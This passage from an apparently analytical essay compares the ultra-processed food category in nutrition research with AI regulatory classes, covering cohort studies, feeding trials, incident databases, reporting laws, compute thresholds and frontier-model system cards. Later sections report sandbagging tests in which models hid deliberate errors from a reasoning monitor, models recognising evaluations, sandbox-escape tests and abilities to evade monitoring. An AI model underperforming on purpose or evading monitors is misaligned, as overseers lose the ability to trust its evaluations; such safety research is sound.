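Fridén and colleagues have a more general objection, which concerns an assumption that statisticians call consistency. To ask what a treatment does, researchers need to be talking about one treatment, or about versions that all have much the same effect. "Eating more ultra-processed food" has many versions. *Association between ultra-processed food consumption and the incidence of type 2 diabetes*, a study of Brazilian public employees, gives a relative risk of 1.20 for each extra 50 grams of processed meat a day and 0.95 for each extra 50 grams of yogurt and dairy sweets. Suppose these figures were causal and could be multiplied. Three people who each added 100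 grams of ultra-processed food a day would then have quite different results:

- 100 grams of processed meat: 1.20 × 1.20 = 1.44
- 50 grams of each: 1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14
- 100 grams of yogurt and dairy sweets: 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90

The figure for the whole food category averages the effects of the foods in it, weighted by how much of each a particular population eats. It may not apply in a country where people eat more yogurt and less sausage. An average for the EU's high-risk class of AI systems would have the same weakness, because it would depend on how many credit scorers and border systems were in use at the time.

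### More outcomes than diabetes

Defenders of the category can reasonably reply that a food with no link to diabetes may still be linked to something else. Canhada, Vigo and colleagues (2024), including Carlos Monteiro, tested this in the same Brazilian cohort in *Associations of Ultra-Processed Food Intake*. They followed participants for about eight years and looked at nine outcomes, including large weight gain, high blood pressure, depression and anxiety. Total intake of ultra-processed food predicted all nine. For each extra 293 grams a day, the relative risk ranged from 1.06 for high blood pressure to 1.30 for depressive episodes.

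They then split the total into nine subtypes. Seven predicted at least one bad outcome. Packaged bread, for example, was associated with less metabolic syndrome (a cluster of risk factors for heart disease and diabetes) but more anxiety. Of the other two, spreads had no clear link with any outcome, and the subtype for yogurt and dairy sweets was associated with less diabetes.

Canhada and colleagues also removed the subtypes that individually predicted an outcome and tested the rest together. The remaining foods still predicted common mental disorders, anxiety disorders, and large gains in weight and waist size, with relative risks between 1.05 and 1.09. However, they were associated with a lower risk of diabetes. The researchers take their results as a reason to avoid ultra-processed food in general.

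This is better evidence for the whole category than the total alone, but the remainder still included suspect foods. Sweetened drinks, which made up about a third of all ultra-processed intake by weight, stayed in the remainder for weight gain and anxiety because they had no clear individual link with either. The remainder predicted harm without sweetened drinks only for common mental disorders. A stricter test would remove drinks and processed meat from every analysis and see what the other seven subtypes predict.

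### Chance, confounding and comparisons

When researchers test many subtypes, some will seem harmful or protective by luck. By the usual standard, a test of a food with no effect gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 percent

Monteiro and Rezende (2024) raise this problem in *Are all ultra-processed foods bad for health?*, a letter about the EPIC results. They add that five of the ten subtypes each made up less than 1 percent of people's food, and that plant-based alternatives made up only 0.1 percent, too little for a reliable estimate.

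Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Ten tests of foods with no effect would produce 0.5 false positives on average at the 5 percent significance threshold, but EPIC found seven clear links. A common correction divides that threshold by the number of tests, in this case ten. The links for savoury snacks, ready meals and plant-based alternatives are then no longer statistically significant. Animal-based products and sweetened drinks are still associated with more diabetes, and breads and sweets with less.

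In the Brazilian study, the same arithmetic supports the defenders. Nine subtypes and nine outcomes make 81 tests, which should give about four false positives, two in each direction. Canhada and colleagues found 18 clear links with higher risk and two with lower risk. The two links with lower risk are about what chance would produce, although other cohorts have also linked yogurt with less diabetes.

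Confounding, where something else affects both what people eat and whether they fall ill, is harder to rule out. People who eat a lot of ultra-processed food are often poorer and may also smoke more or sleep worse. Researchers adjust for what they have measured, but EPIC had no information on family history of diabetes for half its participants. *Ultra-processed food exposure and health outcomes* (Dinu, Lotti and colleagues, 2026), a review that presents both sides, concludes that confounding may partly explain the links found in this field.

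One way to judge the danger is the E-value, which tells how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain a link away. For a hazard ratio above 1 and a fairly rare disease, the formula is:

E = HR + √(HR × (HR − 1))

This gives about 1.6 for the overall EPIC ratio of 1.17. An unmeasured factor could therefore account for the whole link if it were associated with a 60 percent increase in both ultra-processed eating and diabetes, beyond everything the researchers had adjusted for. Such a factor would be fairly strong but not implausible.

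The result for sweets may reflect confounding, since few nutritionists believe that desserts prevent diabetes. People who know they are at risk may already have cut down on sweets, or may not admit how many they eat, and either would make sweets look protective. If so, confounding could also explain some of the benefit that EPIC shows for bread and cereals. But critics can make the same argument about the whole category. In his reply to the letter, Dicken (2024) cites an analysis that linked total ultra-processed intake with accidental deaths, which food processing is unlikely to cause. Defenders of the category who dismiss the subtype results because of confounding therefore can't accept the result for total intake at face value.

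Monteiro and Rezende have a stronger objection to the comparison. The EPIC model compared ultra-processed bread with the average of everything people ate or drank that was not ultra-processed, which by weight was largely drinks such as tea, coffee and water. To find out whether ultra-processing makes bread worse, researchers would have to compare a packaged loaf containing emulsifiers with a plain one. Dicken replies that EPIC instead tested whether people who ate more of some ultra-processed foods in place of other food had less diabetes. Both questions matter for policy, because a tax on packaged bread might do good if people bought plain bread instead, but harm if they bought sausages.

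Measurement errors also affect subtypes more than totals. If a questionnaire records some packaged cakes as packaged biscuits, both subtype figures are wrong but the total is unchanged. Monteiro, Rezende and colleagues (2026) use this argument against subtype studies in *Authors’ reply*, a letter in *The Lancet*. They add that such errors usually make links look weaker, so the true link for the whole category may be stronger than it appears. However, randomly confusing two subtypes tends to make them look more alike, so it is unlikely to explain why processed meat and bread look so different, although errors in several related foods can occasionally push an estimate in an unexpected direction.

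The finding that sweetened drinks and processed meat are worse than the rest is fairly reliable because it recurs across countries and diseases. The evidence that bread or yogurt *prevents* disease is much weaker. Savoury snacks show why replication matters, since they were associated with more diabetes in EPIC but less in the American cohorts.

### The dispute over industry money

Some defenders of NOVA think the interest in harmless ultra-processed foods comes largely from the companies that sell them. In the *BMJ* article *Misleading narrative of "healthy" ultraprocessed foods*, Rezende and colleagues (2026) argue that food corporations have challenged evidence, lobbied against regulation and funded favourable research. They say companies used to claim that no food is harmful in moderation, and now claim that only some ultra-processed foods are harmful.

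The food industry's trade body, FoodDrinkEurope, states in its *Scientific critique of ‘ultra-processed foods’ (UPFs) classifications* (2026) that each of its arguments comes from independent, peer-reviewed research. Dirk Jacobs and Rafael Sampson of FoodDrinkEurope had already written to *The Lancet* about a series of papers critical of the industry. According to *Weekend reading* (2026), a blog post by the nutrition researcher Marion Nestle, who co-wrote two of those papers, Jacobs and Sampson complained that the series looked like a campaign to shut down criticism and dismissed expertise out of hand.

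In the *Authors' reply*, Monteiro, Nestle and their colleagues answer that FoodDrinkEurope's members include many of the largest makers of ultra-processed food. They argue that declaring a conflict of interest does not remove the bias, and they compare limits on industry funding to editors' rule of excluding reviewers who have conflicts. They also declare that Bloomberg Philanthropies, a foundation that supports public-health campaigns, funded the series, and that Monteiro helped to develop NOVA. Neither fact makes their evidence wrong, but researchers can also have a stake in a theory that built their reputation.

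The food industry's history of funding favourable research is a good reason to look harder at studies that companies paid for. It is not a reason to dismiss the subtype results, because much of the best evidence for them did not come from the industry. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, funded the EPIC analysis, and public grants support the American cohorts. Such studies can be right even when FoodDrinkEurope quotes them for commercial reasons.

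### AI incident databases

AI does not yet have an equivalent of a cohort study that splits a category into subtypes. The nearest thing to outcome records is two public collections of incidents. The AI Incident Database, online since 2020, takes reports from the public, mostly based on news stories. Its editors decide which reports describe an event where an AI system harmed or nearly harmed someone. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches the news for AI incidents and groups articles about the same event.

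Both incident databases start with a harm and work back to a system, whereas a cohort study also follows people who stay healthy. An incident database is like a hospital's list of diabetes patients with notes on what each one ate. If most of them drank cola, we could conclude little about cola without knowing how many healthy people drank it too.

The databases therefore cannot show whether high-risk uses do more harm, or worse harm, than other uses of AI. No published study appears to have compared rates of harm inside and outside the EU's high-risk class. Sorting the incidents by tier would be difficult because news stories seldom report a system's intended purpose, which determines whether the system falls under Annex III. The people sorting them would also need to agree, and Hanif's participants often disagreed even when they had much fuller descriptions.

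Individual cases show that harms differ in kind across the areas of Annex III. In law enforcement, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 and held him for a day for a theft he had not committed, after face-recognition software matched his licence photo to a security video. In public benefits, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, after a risk-scoring model had helped to select claims for checks. The families lost money and in some cases their homes. In employment, Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting program that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". The women affected might have lost a chance at a job they would never have known about.

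Serious harm also happens outside the high-risk class. In 2024, fraudsters on a video call used AI-generated likenesses of colleagues to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong into transferring about 25 million dollars. A program that generates video is not high-risk under Annex III just because criminals can misuse it. Cases like these show that a kind of harm is possible, but a list of memorable cases would look much the same whether high-risk systems were ten times as dangerous as the others or no more dangerous.

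### Why incident counts are not rates

The number of incidents in a database depends on at least three things besides the editors' rules:

Recorded incidents = systems in use × harmful events per system × share of events that become public

Suppose that a country has 1,000 hiring programs and 100 video generators, and that an incident database covers both for a year:

| | Systems in use | Harmful events per system | Total harmful events | Share that becomes public | Recorded incidents |
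|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring programs | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| Video generators | 100 | 1 | 100 | 40% | 40 |

The video generators have twice as many recorded incidents, although the hiring programs cause twenty times as many harmful events in total and twice as many per system. Someone who saw only the last column would wrongly rank the video generators as more harmful. For real systems, nobody has reliable figures for the other columns.

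The share of AI incidents that becomes public probably varies a great deal between uses. A fraud victim knows that the money is gone, while a rejected job applicant usually cannot tell whether a program made a mistake. An asylum seeker wrongly flagged by a border system may be unable to contact a journalist. Reporting is therefore likely to be weakest for some of the harms that Annex III is meant to prevent. Reporting also changes over time, so a rise in recorded incidents may reflect more harm from AI, wider use of it, or greater interest from newspapers.

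Incidents also differ in how much harm they involve. A database can record a wrongful arrest as one entry and a benefits scandal with tens of thousands of victims as another, so counting entries gives the two equal weight. Counting victims instead would give a day in a cell the same weight as a delayed payment.

Choosing the right comparison is a problem here, as it is in the studies of bread. A hiring program that wrongly rejects 5 percent of good applicants does harm, but the recruiter it replaced may have rejected 8 percent. The recruiter is the better comparison for an employer deciding whether to use the program, while legislators deciding whether hiring belongs in the high-risk class might want to compare the program with other AI systems.

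Better records exist for self-driving cars. American regulators have required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes the distance its cars have driven. Researchers can use these figures to calculate crashes per mile and compare the rate with that of human drivers. The equivalent for hiring or credit would be the number of people a program assessed and the number it wrongly turned down, but there are no comparable public figures for either use as a whole.

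### What the reporting laws will add

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to a national authority. The provider normally has 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if critical infrastructure has been seriously and irreversibly disrupted. Serious incidents also include serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Such breaches rarely make the news, so the reports could reveal harms that the public databases miss.

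Because the high-risk duties have been postponed, there are unlikely to be enough reports to be useful before 2028. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. Researchers will need to combine both sources to get the full record of a tumour-detection program, and the authorities may not let them see the reports.

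The Act will also supply part of the missing denominator. Providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database, although the entries for policing, migration and border control will not be public, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. Once the registers and incident reports exist, an authority could compare the number of reports per registered system in education and employment. That would be a first step towards a subtype study, but the registers will not show how many people each system assesses.

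Comparing the high-risk class with other systems will remain much harder. Providers of other systems generally don't have to register them or report incidents under Article 73. If an exam scorer and an AI tutor do equal harm, only the scorer's provider has to report it, so the reporting rules alone will make the high-risk class look more dangerous. Even within the class, a provider that checks its system's decisions for bias will find more to report than one that doesn't.

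Reporting on the largest models has started earlier, because the EU's duties for systemic-risk models already apply, with reports going to its AI Office. Since 1 January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include losing control of a model, if this injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. From 1 January 2027, California's office must publish an anonymised summary every year, and New York's law will require reports within 72 hours.

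No one will be able to match incidents to models from a summary without names, and the summary will omit models below the compute threshold. The events are also meant to be rare, so the first summaries may contain few or none. If 30 frontier models each had an independent 10 percent chance of an incident in a year, there would be a 4 percent chance that none had one (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). A year without incidents could therefore rule out very high risks, but it could not distinguish a risk of 5 percent per model from one of 0.05 percent.

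## Controlled tests: feeding trials and evaluations of AI hazards

Researchers can sometimes test for a hazard directly instead of waiting for harm to show up in records. They can put people on a diet and weigh them, or give an AI model a dangerous kind of task in a closed environment and see whether it succeeds. Such tests are short and artificial, but researchers control the conditions, so they can study one property of a food or one hazard of a model at a time.

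### Two diets, the same people

In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) had ten men and ten women live in a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital for 28 days. The researchers offered each participant a diet that was about 81 percent ultra-processed by calories for two weeks and a diet with no ultra-processed food for two weeks, in random order. Both diets contained about twice the calories participants needed, and they could eat as much as they liked. Participants ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, while on the other diet they lost 0.9 kilograms.

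Each participant ate both diets in random order, which removes the confounding that weakens cohort studies. Income, smoking habits and family history, measured or not, were the same on both sides of the comparison. That is why Hall, in NIH's *IRP study finds heavily processed foods cause overeating and weight gain*, called the trial the first study to demonstrate causality. But two weeks on a diet is too short to show who develops diabetes, so researchers still need cohort studies for that.

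The trial's two menus differed in more than processing. The researchers had matched the meals for calories, carbohydrate, fat, sugar, salt and fibre. They also matched energy density (calories per gram), but only by counting the drinks they had used to add fibre to the ultra-processed meals. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 calories per gram and the others 1.06. People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster. The extra protein in the unprocessed diet may have mattered too. Hall and colleagues calculated that, if people keep eating until they have had enough protein, it could explain at most half of the difference in intake.

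The trial also had only one seven-day menu for each diet. Its statistics support the conclusion that other people would overeat on that ultra-processed menu, but not any conclusion about how people would react to a different one.

A later trial used a much healthier ultra-processed diet. For *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) recruited 55 London hospital staff who were overweight or obese, 50 of them women. Participants ate minimally processed food for eight weeks and ultra-processed food for eight weeks, in random order, with a four-week break in between. Both diets followed the British government's dietary guidelines. Participants lost 2.06 percent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 percent on the ultra-processed one.

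People therefore gained weight on one ultra-processed diet and lost it on another. Dicken and colleagues think the London participants lost weight because the trial food was better than their usual diet, in which 67 percent of calories already came from ultra-processed food.

Processing may still explain why participants lost about twice as much weight on the minimally processed diet. However, the ultra-processed diet again had more calories per gram, and participants rated the minimally processed food lower for flavour. Ten people dropped out while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed one, so some who stayed may have eaten less because they liked the food less.

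The blood test results were mixed. Triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, fell more on the minimally processed diet, but LDL ("bad") cholesterol fell more on the ultra-processed diet, by 0.38 millimoles per litre compared with 0.13. A 2026 review, *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, reports the cholesterol result the wrong way round.

Two smaller trials had different results for how much people eat. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, a 2026 review, describes a Japanese trial in which nine men ate 814 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet, although that diet also had much less fibre. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* describes a trial in which 43 young men spent three weeks on each diet. Their calorie intake did not differ significantly, but they lost weight on the diet with almost no ultra-processed food. This trial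 is weaker evidence than Hall's because the men ate at home and nobody checked objectively whether they kept to the diets.

### Changing one property inside the group

If ultra-processing itself made people overeat, two almost entirely ultra-processed diets should lead to similar intakes. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, tested this by giving 41 Dutch adults two such diets for two weeks each. Both diets got about 95 percent of their calories from ultra-processed food and had the same energy density, and participants liked them equally. They differed mainly in texture. One consisted of foods that people tend to eat slowly, and the other of foods that they tend to eat fast.

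Participants ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet, almost three-quarters of the difference that Hall and colleagues found between an ultra-processed diet and an unprocessed one. The two figures come from different people and menus, so texture doesn't necessarily explain three-quarters of Hall's result. Even so, calorie intake can differ nearly as much between two Group 4 diets as between a Group 4 diet and an unprocessed one.

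Fat also supplied less of the energy in the slow diet, 22 percent of the calories served compared with 33 percent in the other diet. Adjusting for this still left a difference of 310 calories. Body weight did not differ between the diets, though participants lost 0.43 kilograms of fat on the slow one.

*Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life* cites an experiment by Teo and colleagues in which texture affected how much people ate, whether the meals were minimally processed or ultra-processed. A rule about soft, quickly eaten food would therefore cover some minimally processed foods (Group 1) and leave out some ultra-processed ones (Group 4).

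Hall's team has since run a larger trial to separate two other properties. One is energy density. The other is "hyper-palatability", meaning that a food is high in certain pairs of nutrients, such as fat and salt. According to BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, a copy of the trial's registration, it enrolled 66 people, ended in August 2025 and had four diets:

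| Diet | Energy density | Hyper-palatable foods |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-processed A | High | Many |
| Ultra-processed B | High | Few |
| Ultra-processed C | Low | Few |
| Unprocessed | Low | Few |

Comparing A with B shows the effect of hyper-palatability, and comparing B with C shows the effect of energy density. The comparison between C and the unprocessed diet matters most for NOVA. If people eat equally little on both, hyper-palatability and energy density probably explain most of the overeating. If they still eat more on C, something else about ultra-processed food matters, such as its texture. Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer in October 2025 that the team was still analysing the data.

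### Hazard ratings for frontier models

AI companies test their most capable models before release and publish many of the results in documents called system cards. System cards usually rate each hazard separately, whereas American state laws classify a model as either frontier or not.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat, and Critical if it could help an expert create a dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without people. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI also rates AI self-improvement, which is a hazard because a model that speeds up AI research may leave people less time to develop safeguards.

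The table adds ratings from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. The Google report is a year old, but it includes manipulation, which means using a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour in harmful ways.

| Models | Biology and chemistry | Cyber offence | AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | High | Critical | Below High | Not a category |
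| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (July 2026) | High | High | Below High | Not a category |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Below Google's critical level | Below Google's critical level | Below Google's critical level | Below Google's critical level |

Google's "critical" level is the point at which a model needs extra safeguards, so it is closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical.

Astra, Sol and Gemini 3 Pro were probably all trained with more than 10^26 operations, although OpenAI's card for Astra gives no figure. If so, all three would be frontier models in California, subject to the same duties. Yet their hazard profiles differ: Astra is Critical in cyber offence, Sol is High, and Gemini 3 Pro was below the level at which Google requires extra safeguards. Terra and Luna are cheaper than Sol and presumably smaller, so they may be below the compute threshold, but OpenAI gave them the same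 ratings as Sol.

Anthropic uses its own scale. R&D World reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has "CB-1" capabilities in biology and chemistry, which means it could make it easier for someone with a basic technical background to make a weapon. "CB-2" is for models that can replace expert knowledge in creating new threats. These levels resemble OpenAI's High and Critical, but nobody has shown that a model at CB-1 would be rated High, or the reverse. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 and its sister model Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

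Anthropic also assesses the risk that a model causes a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. It now rates this risk as "low" instead of "very low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests made it less certain. A rating can therefore get worse when a developer realizes it knows less than it thought, even if the model's abilities have not changed.

OpenAI's models have no rating for manipulation in the table because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in 2025. The missing rating is not evidence of how well they can manipulate people. Readers also can't add up the ratings across a row, because the ratings refer to different harms.

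### From one model to the next

The scores behind the ratings show how unevenly hazards can change. OpenAI released Sol in July 2026 and Astra in September. The table compares them on tests by OpenAI and two outside organisations, the security company Irregular and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Finding and exploiting flaws in real products (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
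| Cyber | Long attack scenarios (Irregular) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Cyber | Breaking out of restricted software (OpenAI) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Biology | Knowledge of human pathogens (SecureBio) | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Biology | Predicting how well variants of a viral shell assemble (OpenAI) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Biology | Predicting the effects of mutations on a human protein (OpenAI) | 0.30 | 0.40 |

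In cyber offence, Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's 226 challenges as Sol. Their biology scores were mostly about the same. Astra did better than Sol on the human protein and set a record on one of SecureBio's virology tests, but did worse on another SecureBio test. OpenAI also found that Astra was better at AI research tasks. For example, it solved 78 percent of the real debugging problems in a set that had taken the company's researchers hours or days. That was still below the threshold for High.

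Two models from one company are enough to show that a new model can be much more dangerous than its predecessor in one field and hardly more dangerous in another. A label that only distinguishes frontier models from the rest puts both models in the same category despite this change. The sample is too small to show how closely the hazards are correlated in general.

The thresholds for the separate ratings are also arbitrary. OpenAI admits that thresholds are hard to set for several of its new biology tests, and bases them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra was below the Critical threshold on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for advanced biology. It scored 0.528 on the viral-shell test, not far below the preliminary threshold of 0.600. Different experts might have set that threshold at 0.5, which Astra would have exceeded.

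### Biology models below the compute line

Some models that could help cause biological harm are trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Specialised biology models learn from protein or DNA sequences and predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. ESM3, one of the larger protein models, took about 10^24 operations to train, roughly a hundredth of the American threshold and a tenth of the EU's.

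The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, published in 2025 by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in the group of greatest concern. Eight of those 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and run them. Releasing such a tool does not make its developer a frontier developer, however dangerous the tool may be. Lowering the compute threshold to cover the 13 would also cover many of the other 44, which seem to need less attention.

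OpenAI's tests of Astra include two direct comparisons with specialised software. In one, Astra designed DNA sequences for certain proteins to bind to, and OpenAI compared them with designs from Ledidi, a free program for the task. Astra's designs were better in only 11 percent of 550 tasks. A frontier model can therefore be worse at a biological task than a free tool that no compute threshold covers. The result is not conclusive, because OpenAI scored the designs with other prediction models instead of testing them in a laboratory. This is partly why OpenAI is retiring the test.

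In the other comparison, the viral-shell test, a simple method based on the protein model ESM-2 scored 0.288, while Astra scored 0.528. But OpenAI had also given Astra the output of a protein model, along with 5,000 examples, a programming environment and web search. Astra's score therefore measures a combination of general and specialised software.

Such combinations make it harder to separate the two kinds of model. SecureBio took a version of Astra that lacked the usual refusals and asked it to rebuild six biological AI models from the papers describing them. On average, its copies reached 83 percent of the published performance, up from 69 percent for Sol. Someone with access to such a version might not need to download a specialised biological model.

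General models can now design proteins too. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 showed evidence of binding to all five targets in laboratory tests. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. Researchers also design proteins to develop new medicines, so this ability is not a hazard in itself. But safeguards that cover only specialised models would miss general models that can design proteins.

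### A hiring audit and a cancer trial

High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act are harder to test as a class because they perform different tasks. Two of the best-known controlled tests concern hiring and medicine.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, examined three language models that can score how well a CV fits a job description. They used more than 500 CVs and more than 500 job descriptions, and varied the names on the CVs. The models favoured names common among white Americans in 85 percent of comparisons and names common among Black Americans in 9 percent. Because the same CV could appear under different names, much as each participant in some feeding trials eats both diets, differences in experience or education could not explain the result.

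The medical test was MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. For a randomly chosen half, AI software rated each scan, and the rating determined whether one or two radiologists read it. For the other half, two radiologists read every scan without AI. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors find between one screening and the next. Some are new, and others were missed at the screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial achieved its aim of showing that AI was no worse. The software also reduced the number of readings by 44 percent.

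The two results have no common unit, because the audit counted comparisons in which a model preferred one group's names, and the trial counted cancers. Even if the audit had counted qualified applicants the models overlooked, a missed applicant would not be as serious as a missed cancer, though both are false negatives.

Each test also leaves out what the other measured. A breast-screening system with a good average result could still miss cancers more often in one ethnic group. A hiring program could treat all names alike and still reject most of the best candidates. To compare the two systems properly, a regulator would need to measure both accuracy and unequal treatment in each, then judge how much weight to give unequal treatment relative to missed cases.

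The studies also made different comparisons. MASAI compared screening with AI to ordinary screening, so a hospital can use its result to judge what might change if it introduced the software. Wilson and Caliskan compared names with each other rather than software with human recruiters, so an employer could not infer from their result whether switching to the software would make hiring less fair. They also tested openly available models, not the products that employers buy, which may have extra filters.

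### What a score depends on

A test measures an AI system with a particular set of tools, instructions and safeguards. In one cyber test, OpenAI's staff gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents and let it try to break into a widely used browser. It broke into a weakened version after 29 hours and the current public version 12 hours later. Irregular tested Astra without internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully protected target. The two teams may have meant different things by "fully protected", but their results suggest different answers to a question that is part of the definition of Critical.

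OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, since better tools or further training might reveal greater capabilities. But a successful test does not show what most users can do, because few people will run 64 agents for more than a day and the public product's filters block many requests.

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as separate products but says they are the same underlying model. Fable has extra filters, which would probably make it much less useful to a stranger who wants help with an attack. A classification based on training compute would still put both products in the same tier, as would a test of the model without its filters.

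Refusals can also change a rating. Astra got 63 percent of a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge right, below the expert score of 80 percent that OpenAI uses as a threshold, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. Astra's real ability is somewhere between these figures and could be on either side of the threshold. Astra passed three of the four tests for the High level in biology with this adjustment and would have passed only two without it. OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution and notes that laboratory studies may change that conclusion.

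Those laboratory studies resemble a feeding trial more than a list of questions does. In an "uplift" study, researchers compare people who have help from a model with people who do not, and measure how much better the first group does. The result would describe an ability to cause harm. To estimate the risk, researchers would also need to estimate how many people want to cause that harm and how many of them would get past the safeguards.

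Some scores are too high because the test material was in the model's training data. Astra got full marks on a public cyber test based on known flaws, and OpenAI suspects that it had memorized some of them. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with another that it recalled from a later year. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version, so memorization does not explain the whole improvement.

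A model may also detect that it is being tested. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its tests of Astra's behaviour, because a model that behaves well in a test it recognises may behave differently elsewhere. In one biology test, earlier versions of Astra guessed a fact that was supposed to be hidden, because a variable's name revealed it.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide its abilities when told to. When the company told Astra and Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both models' scores fell from about 85 to 69 percent. When OpenAI also told them to conceal what they were doing, a monitor that read their written reasoning still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch Astra reliably if the model tried this without being told to.

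Both models were following instructions, so the experiment does not show that Astra has hidden anything by choice. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. Without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems with an estimated difficulty of 31 minutes on the institute's scale, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

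A compute threshold has one advantage over a capability test, in which a model can give wrong answers on purpose. The threshold depends on how many operations the developer used to train the model, which the model cannot change.

Nutrition researchers have a similar problem, because people may eat differently if they know what a trial is about. Forde and colleagues told participants that the study was about types of protein, and asked them at the end what they thought its real aim was. Only 4 of the 41 guessed that it involved texture or eating speed. Asking Astra the same question would be less informative, because a model that had recognised a test could hide this by giving a false answer.

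## Measurements of AI models: training compute and general capability

A model may cheat on capability tests, and nobody can run them until the model exists. A developer can estimate training compute from its plans before training starts, which helps to explain why the EU, California, New York and Illinois all use the number of training operations to decide which models get extra duties. But a compute threshold can sort models by danger only if more compute usually means more ability. A single class with one set of duties is justified only if the dangerous abilities also rise together.

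### Why laws count operations

In September 2024, California's governor asked three academics for advice on governing AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by the group they led (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), compares four things that a law could measure: the developer (such as number of employees), the resources used to build the model (such as training compute), the model itself (such as test results) and its impact (such as number of users). The report recommends choosing what to measure based on the law's aim. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can exempt small companies, and one that wants to prevent cyberattacks can test how well models find software flaws.

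The measure that fits the aim best may be impractical, so they also consider when people can know the answer and who can check it:

| Measure | When people can know it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Companies that run or monitor data centres |
| Results of hazard tests | After training | Outside testers with access to the model |
| Number of users | After release | Possibly nobody, if anyone can download the model |

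It is useful for developers to know early whether a law covers their model, because some duties make sense only during development. A developer can't follow rules about training data if it learns only after releasing the model that they apply. Outside checks matter because companies may otherwise decide that a law doesn't cover them. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier New York AI law under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and widespread non-compliance may have followed.

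The operator of a data centre can check training compute without seeing the model. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Each chip can do 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 percent of its capacity:

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

This is just above the American threshold. The check is weaker when a developer owns its data centres or when the operator cannot tell how many of the operations were used for training.

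### How many models are above the threshold

A forecast of the number of models comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. The first model in it with an estimate above 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which the company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI extrapolated from past trends in spending, chips and numbers of models, and added two more extreme scenarios:

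| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms | About 80 | 528 |

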